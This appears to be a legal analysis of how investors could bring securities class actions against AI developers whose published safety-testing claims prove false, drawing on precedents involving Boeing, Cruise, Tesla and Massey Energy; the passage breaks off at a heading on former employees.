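# Shareholder class actions over false AI safety claims as a supplement to government oversight

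## Where the idea comes from and the law it uses

In a securities class action, a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought a company's shares or other securities in a given period. They usually allege that the company said something false, that this kept the share price too high, and that buyers lost money once the truth came out.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now say publicly that they have tested a model for dangerous behaviour, such as helping someone build a weapon or deceiving its users, and report what they found. If a developer never ran the tests, or misreported the results, people who bought its shares may be able to sue together. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have done so. The argument that such suits would usefully add to the work of government agencies goes back to a 1941 article.

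### The argument of 1941

Kalven and Rosenfield wrote *The Contemporary Function of the Class Suit* (1941) in the wake of the New Deal, when Congress had spent years defining new wrongs and setting up agencies to police them. Nagareda (2008), in *Class Actions in the Administrative State*, credits the article as the first major analysis of the class action as an institution. Kalven and Rosenfield mention securities fraud on their first page, alongside monopoly. Both can do a great deal of damage in total but very little to any one person, and both are hard to prove.

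That combination stops people from suing. If a false statement raises a share's price by $4, a small investor who buys fifty shares loses $200. To get it back, she has to show what the company knew, and an economist has to work out how much the falsehood added to the price. *Class Actions and State Authority* (Issacharoff, 2012) describes an antitrust case in which a federal appeals court put the cost of the economic experts alone at close to a million dollars. As Judge Richard Posner put it, "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30." Lawyers call these negative-value claims because they cost more to pursue than they bring in. Many victims will not know that they have one. Kalven and Rosenfield thought that if everyone had to sue alone, enforcement would be patchy or absent.

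An agency can take on a case that no single victim would, but Kalven and Rosenfield doubted that any realistic agency budget would be large enough. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, had more staff when they wrote than it did later. It had 1,723 employees in 1941 and only 666 by 1955.

A class action gets around the problem by combining the claims. A million investors who lost $200 each have together lost $200 million, and a lawyer who can expect a share of that sum will pay the economists herself and wait to be reimbursed. Private parties supply most of what the suit needs apart from the courts, which the government provides.

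Kalven and Rosenfield wanted private suits and government agencies to develop "side by side" and "to check and complement each other", not for the suits to replace the agencies. Private suits can check an agency because a lawyer who owes her job to no official can sue when the agency is slow or too friendly with the company, as well as when it is short of money. Kalven and Rosenfield also recognized that private plaintiffs might insist on "the harshest results and the most technical interpretations", since they have little reason to let a minor violation go.

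The argument about small losses applies to some shareholders of AI developers more than others. Pension funds and index funds own much of any large listed company, and a fund that has lost tens of millions of dollars can afford to sue alone. The argument about ignorance applies to nearly all shareholders, because even a fund with a hundred analysts cannot tell whether a laboratory ran a test that it says it ran.

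A larger mismatch is in the law that the plaintiffs enforce. In the securities example of 1941, the agency and the investors go after the same fraud. An investor who sues an AI developer is enforcing its duty to be honest with people who trade its shares, not a duty to test models or make them safe. A developer that openly says it ran no tests has not lied to her. So these suits can add to the oversight of AI only where a developer has said something definite enough to be false, whether voluntarily or because a law required it.

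### How the argument has held up

In 1941, the judgment in most class suits for damages bound only the people who had actively joined. Kalven and Rosenfield defended a practice that let class members sit out the case and join after a win. Marcus (2013), in *The History of the Modern Class Action, Part I*, dates the current era of class actions from 1 July 1966, when a new version of Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure took effect. Under the new rule, a judgment in a suit for damages binds every class member who does not opt out. A judge must first certify the class, which means finding, among other things, that the members' claims have enough in common for one court to decide them together. Bernfeld, in *Class Actions and Federal Securities Laws*, connected the new rule to a long-standing problem for investors, who often do not know that anyone has wronged them and, if they do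 know, may find that suing costs far more than they can recover.

By 1997 the Supreme Court was calling the pooling of small claims the policy "at the very core of the class action mechanism," but that did not settle whether lawsuits should be used to regulate. Marcus distinguishes two views. Under the "regulatory conception", class actions make up for agencies that lack money or that industry has captured. Under the "adjectival" conception, they are an efficient way to hear many similar claims, and any wider effect is incidental. He finds that courts and Congress balanced the two in the years up to 1980 and never chose between them. The distinction matters for AI because someone who holds the adjectival view can accept that shareholders may sue over false safety claims and still object to a judge who stretches securities law because the technology is dangerous.

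Nagareda thinks that the central argument of the 1941 article won, but that the article missed how these cases end. It mentioned settlement only in passing and assumed that notice to the class and a judge's approval would keep it under control. Settlement has since become the normal outcome when a judge certifies a class and the case survives the defendant's motions to dismiss. Nagareda cites research that found certified class actions two to five times as likely to settle as suits that made class claims but never won certification. Much of this is due to how much defendants could lose at trial. In a 1995 case, Posner wrote that defendants facing perhaps $25 billion in liability "may not wish to roll these dice", even with a good chance of winning. Certification is therefore the first, and probably the last, point at which a judge examines the case closely. This is discouraging for anyone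 who hopes a lawsuit will reveal the truth about a model's testing, because a settlement pays investors but usually leaves open whether the company lied.

Nagareda also faults Kalven and Rosenfield for saying too little about how American law divides authority between the federal government and the states, and between officials and private parties. The federal-state division is less of a problem here because federal law governs the main claims, so judges don't have to apply the rules of fifty states. The division between officials and private parties is a problem because they don't have the same discretion over enforcement. An agency can overlook a technical violation because its staff have more important work, and courts rarely review that choice, but a judge has no comparable freedom to reject a class action just because she thinks it excessive.

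Issacharoff sorts class actions by their relationship to the state. Some challenge it, like the prisoners' suit that forced California to cut its prison population. Others help it or compete with it, and he places securities fraud suits in both of these groups. As evidence that they help, he cites a study by Howell Jackson, in which private class actions accounted for nearly 40 per cent of all sanctions on securities fraud defendants between 2002 and 2004. That figure doesn't show who found the fraud. Platt (2020), in *“Gatekeeping” in the Dark*, points out that companies targeted by the SEC often face private class actions over the same conduct, and that it is unclear whether the agency takes this into account when it chooses its targets. To the extent that private lawyers sue companies the SEC is already pursuing, they increase the penalties without catching anyone new.

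Competition among enforcers is more valuable where officials have reasons to ignore wrongdoing. Issacharoff argues that an industry finds it harder to capture every enforcer when there are more of them. He acknowledges that these enforcers are less accountable to the public and that the amount of enforcement depends largely on what is profitable. He also holds that liability after the event works best where harms vary and nobody is sure of the right precautions. Frontier AI largely fits this description, but the argument is much less reassuring if the harm is irreversible, and damages paid to shareholders would not help the people harmed.

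Scarce public money is still the standard justification. The Supreme Court relied on it in *J.I. Case v. Borak* (1964), when it let shareholders sue over misleading proxy statements, the documents a company uses to ask for their votes. In 1974 the SEC's enforcement division had only 165 professionals to police the largest securities markets in the world, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Enforcement Division*. Cox and Thomas (2004), in *SEC Enforcement Heuristics*, counted the agency's cases from 1997 to 2002 and called the volume "relatively modest".

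Bratton and Wachter (2011) object that this reasoning would justify even a private supplement "that makes no sense". They have a point. If an agency is short-staffed, someone should do more, but that does not show that class actions do the job well, and Congress could fund more staff instead. Whether the suits make companies more truthful is an empirical question.

### The SEC and the two Acts

The SEC oversees the sale and trading of securities in the United States. It requires companies that sell shares to the public to publish their accounts and main risks, reviews their filings, and sues those who break the rules. It can win fines and court orders, and it can pass some of the fines on to defrauded investors, though Cox and Thomas concluded that this offers them only limited relief. It cannot send anyone to prison, because only prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

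The two statutes these lawsuits rely on date from the years after the 1929 crash. The Securities Act of 1933 deals mainly with new issues, in which a company sells securities to the public and must give buyers a prospectus describing what they are buying. The Federal Trade Commission administered it for the first year. In the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, Congress created the SEC, put it in charge of the 1933 Act, and extended federal law to later trading between investors, the exchanges and brokers that handle it, and the regular reports of companies whose shares trade.

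Section 11 of the 1933 Act gives buyers an express right to sue over material errors in the offering document, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It covers only that document. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the 1934 Act a year after Kalven and Rosenfield wrote, covers false statements in any setting, so a blog post or an interview can count. The rule's text gives private investors no right to sue, but a federal court in Pennsylvania found an implied right in 1946, and other courts followed.

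The wider rule is also the harder one to win under. An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 has to prove six things:

1. **Material falsehood:** a false or misleading statement on a point that a reasonable investor would weigh.
2. **Scienter:** the speaker knew that the statement was false or was reckless about it.
3. **Connection:** the falsehood bore on the purchase or sale of a security.
4. **Reliance:** the investor traded because of the falsehood.
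5. **Economic loss:** the investor lost money.
6. **Loss causation:** the falsehood, and not something else, caused the loss.

In a hypothetical case, a listed developer reports that outside biologists tested its new model and got no useful help towards building a weapon. Its managers know that the biologists never finished the tests. Six weeks later, a former employee releases emails showing this, and the shares fall 9 per cent in a day. Lawyers call such news a corrective disclosure because it removes the effect of the false claim from the share price.

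The emails are strong evidence for the first two items. Investors who bought during the six weeks can show a purchase. Someone who bought a year earlier and kept the shares has no claim under the rule, and neither does someone who is harmed by the model but never traded the shares. The company would probably fight hardest over the last item. If a rival released a better model on the same morning, someone would have to work out how much of the 9 per cent was due to the emails.

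Shareholders must show that they relied on the false statement, but very few read a long technical report before they buy. As Issacharoff explains, class treatment would be pointless if every buyer had to testify about what she had read. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) by accepting a presumption known as fraud on the market. In an efficient market, the price reflects public information, including false statements, so a person who buys at the market price is presumed to have relied on the falsehood even if she never saw it. The company can try to rebut this presumption, but without it there would be hardly any securities class actions under Rule 10b-5.

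Congress later tried to curb frivolous shareholder suits with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, or PSLRA. Glater describes its main device, a higher standard for what plaintiffs must allege in their complaint. Plaintiffs generally have to meet this standard before they can demand any of the company's internal documents, which is a problem when the truth about a safety test would be in those documents.

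### What developers say about testing, and who can check it

The most detailed statements are in system cards, which developers publish with their models to report test methods and results. A safety framework is a standing policy that lists the dangers a developer tests for and what the developer will do if it finds them, such as adding safeguards or holding back a release. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Developers also describe their testing in blog posts, and their executives talk about it in interviews, on social media and in front of legislators.

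Outsiders can rarely check any of this. The model that the public uses often has filters around it, and the developer may never have released the version that the testers examined. Developers keep most of the test questions and logs private, partly for good reasons. Publishing a list of hard questions about biological weapons would be dangerous, and the test would be worthless if a model had seen the questions in training. Some outside bodies, including the research organisation METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, get early access, but mostly on terms that the developer has agreed to.

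Evidence that a model can misbehave is also not enough for a securities plaintiff, who needs something closer to proof that the company skipped its tests or misreported the results. An independent researcher could get the public model to do something the system card describes as very unlikely without showing either. An outside auditor signs a listed company's annual accounts, but usually nobody in that position signs a system card, so proof is likely to come from an insider, an accident or an official inquiry.

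### Which developers have publicly traded shares

The fraud-on-the-market presumption applies only to shares that trade on a market, so it matters which developers are listed. Alphabet (the owner of Google), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been listed for years. Other developers moved to go public in 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, reported on 9 June that SpaceX, which owns the maker of the Grok models, would list that Thursday, and that Anthropic had filed the week before for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Its IPO raised $81 billion, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes it as the biggest of all time.

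OpenAI is the large exception. It announced on 8 June that it had filed confidential IPO paperwork with the SEC, because it expected the news to leak, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. It is not clear that growth has held up, since Landymore puts annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, still gave 2027 as the date on 4 December.

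| Developer | Do its shares trade publicly? (early December 2026) | Main routes for investors |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Yes, for years | Rule 10b-5 |
| SpaceX | Yes, since June 2026 | Rule 10b-5 and Section 11, if its bylaws leave room for a group suit |
| Anthropic | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Rule 10b-5 and Section 11 |
| OpenAI | No; confidential draft filing in June 2026, listing planned for 2027 | Rule 10b-5, but without the fraud-on-the-market presumption |

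Investors can't yet sue over OpenAI's draft because they have neither seen it nor bought shares based on it. Among the listed companies, the same false sentence in a system card would lead to very different cases. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so a scandal over the testing of one Gemini model might barely move its share price. Anthropic sells little except its models, so the effect of a similar scandal on its share price should be much easier to see. But its shares have traded for less than three weeks, so a class of open-market buyers could for now include only people who bought in that period.

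## Choosing a safety statement that can support a claim

Under the PSLRA, shareholders must identify in their complaint each statement they call misleading and explain why. A judge then reviews each statement, and most fail. In *College Retirement Equities Fund, et al. v. The Boeing Company, et al* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois examined 341 statements by Boeing and its executives, mostly about the 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes within five months, killing 346 people. The court let 25 statements go forward, some only in part.

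At this stage a judge assumes that the investors' factual allegations are true, so allowing the case to proceed does not mean that anybody lied. The judge decides whether the safety statement is definite enough to be false and important enough to matter, and whether the complaint contains facts that contradict it. Developers' safety statements vary a great deal in how definite they are. The following examples from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet were chosen only for their wording, not because anyone has shown them to be false.

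### Whether investors would care

The Supreme Court set the test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders needed to know before voting on a takeover. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would think it important or, as the Court also put it, would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), which accepted the fraud-on-the-market theory, applied the same test to Rule 10b-5. That case concerned merger talks that might have come to nothing, so the Court added that judges should weigh both how likely an uncertain event is and how much it would matter to the company.

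That helps investors here, because many of the dangers that developers test for are unlikely but very large. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion hides a test result that points to a 5 per cent chance of having to withdraw its main model, which would wipe out 30 per cent of the company's value. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.30 × $500 billion, or $7.5 billion, even though the withdrawal will probably never happen. *Basic* calls for this reasoning, although judges don't usually do the sum and the Court set no threshold.

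Evidence of danger can be material without being statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that as a fixed rule, but added that the mere existence of such reports is not enough. By the same reasoning, a few alarming transcripts from a model's safety tests could be material, depending on what they show and how much of the company's business depends on that model.

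A false statement can be immaterial if investors already know facts that contradict it. In January 2021 Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, said the 737 MAX's return to service followed "one of the most rigorous certification efforts in aviation history". A month earlier, a Senate report had revealed that Boeing officials coached test pilots during that process. The Illinois court held that by then no reasonable investor would have relied on the remark. If outside researchers publish strong evidence against an AI developer's safety claim, that evidence helps shareholders prove the company's later statements about it false, but also makes it harder to sue over them.

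### Whether a system card counts

Rule 10b-5 covers only falsehoods "in connection with" the purchase or sale of a security, and a system card is a technical document that does not discuss shares. A federal court in Michigan faced a similar problem in a suit over Cruise, the driverless-taxi subsidiary of General Motors (GM). In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its account to the press, and later argued that statements about a road accident had no connection with GM's shares.

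Judge Shalina Kumar disagreed in *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025, available on FindLaw). She held that when investors rely on the fraud-on-the-market theory, a public statement only has to affect trading, and that analysts who valued GM would have taken the press coverage into account. She cited *Carter-Wallace*, a 1998 appeal about technical drug information in medical journals. The judges there thought it did not matter where the information was published, as long as analysts used the journals to study drug companies.

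A system card is probably the AI industry's nearest equivalent to those journals, and a blog post announcing a new model is an easier case. Both should count if the developer's shares trade publicly. Investors would still want to find analysts or reporters who cited the claim, since a wrong figure in an appendix that nobody in finance read is unlikely to have moved the share price.

They also have to sue the right defendant. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, but the shares are Alphabet's. In Kumar, the court allowed claims over Cruise's statements to the press to proceed against Cruise, even though the investors had traded GM's shares. The court later dismissed the claims against GM. Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an account by GM's own lawyers, reports that the investors had conceded that they were suing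 each defendant only over its own statements, and that the last statements still at issue against GM had come from Cruise's side.

### Facts about a test and reported results

Statements that can be checked against records are the best candidates for a suit. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the company "engaged over 50 experts" to probe the model for dangerous behaviour, and someone with access to the company's records could count them. On the page that launched the model, OpenAI also described GPT-4 as "82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content" than its predecessor.

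In a case about Meta's claims for the safety of its platforms, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) summarises, the judge dismissed a claim that the company had taken "significant steps" against disinformation because it did not describe a "specific and testable characteristic" of the platform. But the judge thought investors could potentially sue over Meta's denial of any causal link between social media and polarization, because that denial could be objectively verified. This is surprising, since social scientists find the causal question hard to answer. Apparently a statement doesn't have to be easy to check, as long as it addresses a question that has an answer.

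Investors have to disprove exactly what the company said, though. OpenAI qualified its 82 per cent figure as a result on internal evaluations. To show that the figure was false, investors would need evidence that those evaluations produced a different number.

The Cruise investors challenged a statement that Cruise's cars were "safer than a human driver". They calculated that if everyone crashed at Cruise's rate, cars would hit more than 27 children a day. Judge Kumar dismissed the claim because the complaint had no comparable figures for human drivers, who also hit children. Investors challenging a developer's statement that its model is safer than a rival's would likewise need test results for both models.

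A statement about testing can also mislead even if it is literally true. Calhoun described the recertification of the 737 MAX as "thorough, exhaustive testing every step of the way". The Illinois court agreed that this was misleading, because coaching the test pilots broke the testing protocol and investors would have wanted to know that the process was unsound. The claim still failed, because the investors had not adequately alleged that Calhoun knew or that the remark caused a loss. An AI developer would make a similar statement if it truthfully announced that an outside body had evaluated its model before release, but did not mention that the evaluators had two days with an earlier version.

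### Opinions

When Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it reported that safety evaluations had found "negligible potential for catastrophic risk at this time". Calling a risk negligible is a judgment, and no record can confirm it in the way that a payroll can confirm the number of testers. The leading case on such statements of opinion is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015).

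Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes and had written in an offering document that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The government later alleged that some of the contracts involved kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. It left investors three ways to sue:

- They can show that the speaker did not hold the opinion. Emails in which a safety team calls a risk serious would help, if the person who publicly called it low agreed with them.
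- They can show that a fact contained in the opinion was false. The Claude 3 sentence contains one, which is that evaluations took place and reached that conclusion.
- They can show that the company left out facts about the basis for its opinion, so that a reasonable reader would be misled. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

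The last route fits AI safety well. A reader who sees "We believe the risk is low" would assume that somebody ran the relevant tests. If nobody did, the opinion may be misleading even if the chief executive sincerely holds it. But the Court warned that an opinion is not misleading merely because the company knew of some fact that weighed against it, so one worried engineer or one bad result among fifty would probably not be enough.

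*Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but courts now apply it to Rule 10b-5 too. The words "we believe" still help defendants a lot. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) describes how a California judge dismissed a suit against the software company GitLab over its AI tools, partly because the company had consistently used phrases like "we think" and "we feel". The paper calls such qualifiers "an effective defensive tool". That is fair for general optimism about a product, but less convincing for a statement about danger, because readers expect such a belief to rest on tests.

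### Promises and slogans

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This is a promise about the future, and the PSLRA gives such statements special protection. As the Illinois court explained, a company is not liable for a forward-looking statement if it labels it as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It is also not liable if investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. For other statements under Rule 10b-5, recklessness is enough.

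Read literally, the first of these protections would cover a well-hedged promise that the company never meant to keep. Courts can also interpret "forward-looking" broadly. The Illinois court treated Boeing's comments that it was investing in and prioritising safety as forward-looking, although they sound like descriptions of the present.

Investors would do better to look for a later statement by the developer that it kept its promise. "We will test every model for these dangers before release" is a forecast, but the protection for forecasts doesn't cover a statement about the past, such as "We tested this model in line with our policy."

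Slogans cannot support a claim because they are puffery. Anthropic has described its business as "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier", and no judge could say what would make that description false. In the Boeing case, claims based on statements that the company had a "total commitment" to safety or would deliver the "safest airplane in the sky" all failed. The judge, quoting an earlier case, called such remarks "numbingly familiar to the marketplace".

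Whether a safety policy can support a claim depends largely on how specific it is. The judge in the Boeing case found most of the company's codes of conduct too aspirational to sue over, and noted that general statements about compliance are puffery unless the company describes its procedures in "confident detail". But he found that guidelines banning retaliation against employees who raised concerns, and naming the people they could go to, were misleading if those channels mostly didn't work in practice, and that investors would have cared about this after two crashes. This claim also failed for lack of evidence about what executives knew. A safety framework that sets out thresholds, tests and the officials who must approve a release looks more like these guidelines than like a code of ethics.

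### Warnings and silence

Listed companies publish long lists of things that might go wrong. In its annual report for 2018, Alphabet warned that products using AI "can raise new or exacerbate existing ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges". Such warnings normally protect the company, but they can mislead if the company describes something as a possibility when it has already happened.

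The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in a 2021 case against Alphabet that investors could sue over a warning that presents a risk as hypothetical after it has materialised. Google had found a flaw that exposed private data on its Google+ social network, and had been warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet then told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The court applied the same reasoning in 2023 to Facebook, which had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The court didn't require proof that the misuse had already harmed Facebook's business when the company gave the warning. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without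 deciding the question.

Other courts are less receptive. The Illinois court quoted a 2015 ruling from the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio and other states, that risk disclosures are "not meant to educate investors on what harms are currently affecting the company". It then found that Boeing had in any case disclosed both its existing problems and the ones it might face. The difference between courts matters because several frontier developers are based in California. If one of them knows that criminals have used its model to break into hospitals, it would be unwise to tell investors in California that criminals "could" do so. Every prospectus, including Anthropic's, has a section of such warnings, and Section 11 applies to them too.

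A company is safest under Rule 10b-5 if it says nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a company's filings didn't discuss new international shipping rules that were about to reduce demand for a high-sulphur fuel oil its subsidiary stored. The Supreme Court unanimously held that private investors cannot sue over a "pure omission" under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even when another rule required the company to disclose the fact. They can sue over a half-truth, which is a statement that leaves out what a reader would need to understand it correctly. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to his telling them that he had dessert.

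If a developer publishes no system card, investors have nothing to sue over under this rule. A developer that publishes its results on biology and hacking but leaves out a failed test for deception might be liable. Investors would have to argue that the card gave the impression of being complete, and a phrase like "our full set of safety evaluations" would greatly strengthen that argument. Some newer suits allege a different kind of half-truth. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' liability, describes a June 2026 complaint against ZoomInfo, which sells sales software. The investors accept that its AI products exist but allege that the company promoted them without disclosing the damage AI was doing to its older business.

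### Three rulings on safety claims

Two retirement funds in Michigan sued Tesla and Elon Musk over statements from 2019 to 2023 about the company's self-driving technology. In September 2024 a judge in California dismissed the case, *Lamontagne v. Tesla*. According to Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense*, the investors had argued that "superhuman" literally meant safer than a human. The judge thought "superhuman" and "absurdly safe" were vague optimism that nobody could objectively verify. But *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions* (Jacobsen and Liu, 2026) reports that she found Musk's remark that safety "bears out in the statistics" and his mention of "objective numbers" to be actionable, meaning definite enough to sue over.

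But the investors still had to show that the statistics were false or misleading, and they could not. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). It read Musk as comparing a driver who uses the technology with a driver who doesn't, because Tesla told customers that the system needs "a fully attentive driver". Evidence that the software made mistakes on its own did not contradict that comparison. The judges also found no adequate allegation that Musk knew his statements were false. The decision is not binding precedent, and it did not discuss puffery, so it does not endorse the trial judge's distinction between "superhuman" and the statistics. Mealey's reported in January 2026 that the panel had refused to rehear the case.

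In October 2021 Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, told GM investors that its cars operated with "the human out of the loop", although Cruise employed staff who could assist the cars remotely. Judge Kumar held that the investors had adequately alleged that the statement was false, because it suggested that no human was involved, in the car or outside it. She nevertheless dismissed the claim because nothing in the complaint connected Ammann to the data on how often remote staff stepped in. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) lists the claim among those that the court declined to dismiss, but that is true only of the part of the opinion about falsity.

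She also dismissed claims about the phrase "fully driverless". GM and Cruise had repeatedly explained that the phrase meant the car had no safety driver, which was accurate. The allegation that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, did not contradict that explanation.

"Level 4", by contrast, is a grade in a published engineering standard for automated vehicles. A Level 4 system must do all the driving itself within the conditions it is designed for, and when something goes wrong it must bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The investors alleged that remote workers assisted the cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time, sometimes directing them to reverse or make a U-turn, and that cars regularly got stranded in traffic. Kumar let this claim go forward against Cruise, its later chief executive Kyle Vogt and its chief operating officer,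 both of whom had received regular reports on these problems. By the end of May 2026, the investors were asking her to certify a class (Kim, 2026, *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit*).

Investors got their best result in the case against Massey Energy, a coal mining company. Massey promoted its safety record heavily after two miners died in a fire in 2006. Its main evidence was its lost-time injury rate, which is the number of injuries that made a worker miss at least one day or restricted his duties, multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the total hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year, so the rate is roughly the number of these injuries per hundred workers. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people. That September the company admitted that its figures had been too low.

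| Year | Rate Massey first reported | Corrected rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2.05 | 2.63 | 28% |
| 2008 | 1.93 | 2.52 | 30% |
| 2009 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 40% |

In *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia had little difficulty with falsity because Massey had corrected its injury rate itself. Materiality was also straightforward because the company had put the rate in press releases, filings and presentations to analysts, and had told investors that a safe mine was a profitable one. Miners testified that Massey discouraged injured workers from filing the paperwork that would have included them in the rate. An AI developer could similarly improve its reported rate of dangerous answers by telling its graders to count doubtful ones as harmless.

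Massey argued that investors could have looked up its safety violations on a government website. The judge refused to dismiss the case on that basis, because whether the website had informed the market was a question of fact. She also found it misleading to say that violations occurred "from time to time" when inspectors had issued hundreds of citations at one mine.

More unusually, she let investors sue over Massey's slogans that it put safety first and led the industry. She held that these were not mere puffery, because the company's record could prove them true or false and it had tied them so closely to its success. Massey's parent company settled for $265 million in cash, and the judge gave final approval in June 2014, according to *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2014), a page by the investors' lawyers, Labaton Keller Sucharow. The lawyers put the fall in Massey's market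 value at more than $3 billion, so the settlement recovered at most about 9 per cent of it.

Investors should not count on a judge letting claims based on slogans proceed again. In a 2022 case about another coal company, Peabody, the judge allowed the claims about a mine fire but dismissed those based on the other challenged statements, some of them as puffery, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2022). Still, *Massey* would be useful against a developer that markets safety as the reason to buy its models or its shares.

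### The reward for vagueness

Several of these companies made both a vague statement and a more specific one about much the same subject, and the specific one usually put them at greater legal risk.

| Company | Vaguer statement | More definite statement |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | "Superhuman": puffery | Safety "bears out in the statistics": actionable, but not shown to be false |
| Boeing | "The airplane is safe": immaterial | Existing pilot procedures could deal with the faulty software: went forward |
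| Meta | "Significant steps" against disinformation: puffery | No causal link between social media and polarization: potentially actionable |
| Massey | Safety comes first: went forward | Injury rate of 1.67: went forward |

Pao and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the Cruise ruling, where the challenge to "Level 4" passed the test for falsity and the challenge to "fully driverless" did not. They think judges are reluctant to dismiss claims about technical terms they lack the expertise to assess, and expect companies to "gravitate toward broader, less precise descriptions".

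Their prediction is plausible, but the opinion doesn't really support their explanation. Kumar went through the engineering standard in some detail and found specific allegations that Cruise's cars failed to meet it. That standard exposed Cruise because it was a public definition that somebody else had written. The claim over "fully driverless" failed because the companies had defined the phrase in a way that made it true.

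AI developers mostly define their own safety terms. When a company announces that its model is below the "high" risk level, it usually means a level in its own safety framework. It can define that level loosely or revise it before the next release, and investors would have to show that the model failed the test as the company had worded it. A shared standard for describing safety tests, with terms that no single developer could change, would make false claims much easier to challenge.

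An honest developer has less reason to be vague than the table suggests. A precise, true statement is easy to defend, and an innocent mistake is not fraud under Rule 10b-5. AI suits have not been easy to win either. Law360 counted nine rulings on motions to dismiss in AI-related class actions filed between January 2023 and June 2025, and in every one the judge dismissed at least part of the case. But even a weak suit costs money to defend. A company's lawyers can avoid a suit over a number in its system card by removing the number before publication, and Rule 10b-5 does not prevent that.

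## Showing that a claim about safety testing was false and that the company knew

A wrong number in a system card gives investors a specific statement to sue over, but the company holds the test logs that would prove it wrong. The company will normally ask the judge to dismiss the suit, and the PSLRA generally halts discovery, the stage when each side must hand over documents, until the judge rules. Investors therefore have to base their complaint on facts they found some other way.

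### What the complaint has to contain

If investors allege that a statement was misleading based on something they have heard or inferred, they must set out all the facts behind that belief. In every case, they must also "state with particularity facts giving rise to a strong inference" that the speaker had the required state of mind.

The rule about state of mind is stricter here than in other American fraud cases, where plaintiffs must describe the fraud in detail but can simply allege that the defendant knew. Congress wanted to stop lawyers from rushing to sue with little more evidence than a fall in the share price, according to the *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, which the Department of Justice and the SEC filed in October 2024 in a case against the chip maker NVIDIA.

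In *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007), the Supreme Court explained how strong the inference must be. A judge considers the alleged facts together and compares the guilty explanation with the innocent ones. The case can go ahead if a reasonable person would find the guilty explanation "cogent and at least as compelling" as any innocent one. Gaps and ambiguities in the allegations count against the investors.

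Suppose a system card reports that a model gave no useful help in 200 trials on biological weapons, and a former tester says it helped in 12 of them. The company may have hidden the 12 results, or a contractor may have left them out of a spreadsheet without anyone noticing. If the tester remembers telling the head of safety about them a week before publication, an unnoticed mistake becomes a much weaker explanation. If she can only say that they spoke "in the spring", and the card came out in April, the judge can't tell whether the head of safety knew before publication. The Department of Justice warned that even a small uncertainty like this might defeat the inference that the company knew.

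Carelessness is not enough to prove securities fraud. The appeals courts accept recklessness, although the Supreme Court has never decided whether it is enough. The Ninth Circuit requires "deliberate recklessness", which it treats as a form of knowing misconduct. In that circuit, a developer that ran a poor test and sincerely believed the result has probably not committed fraud.

### Former employees

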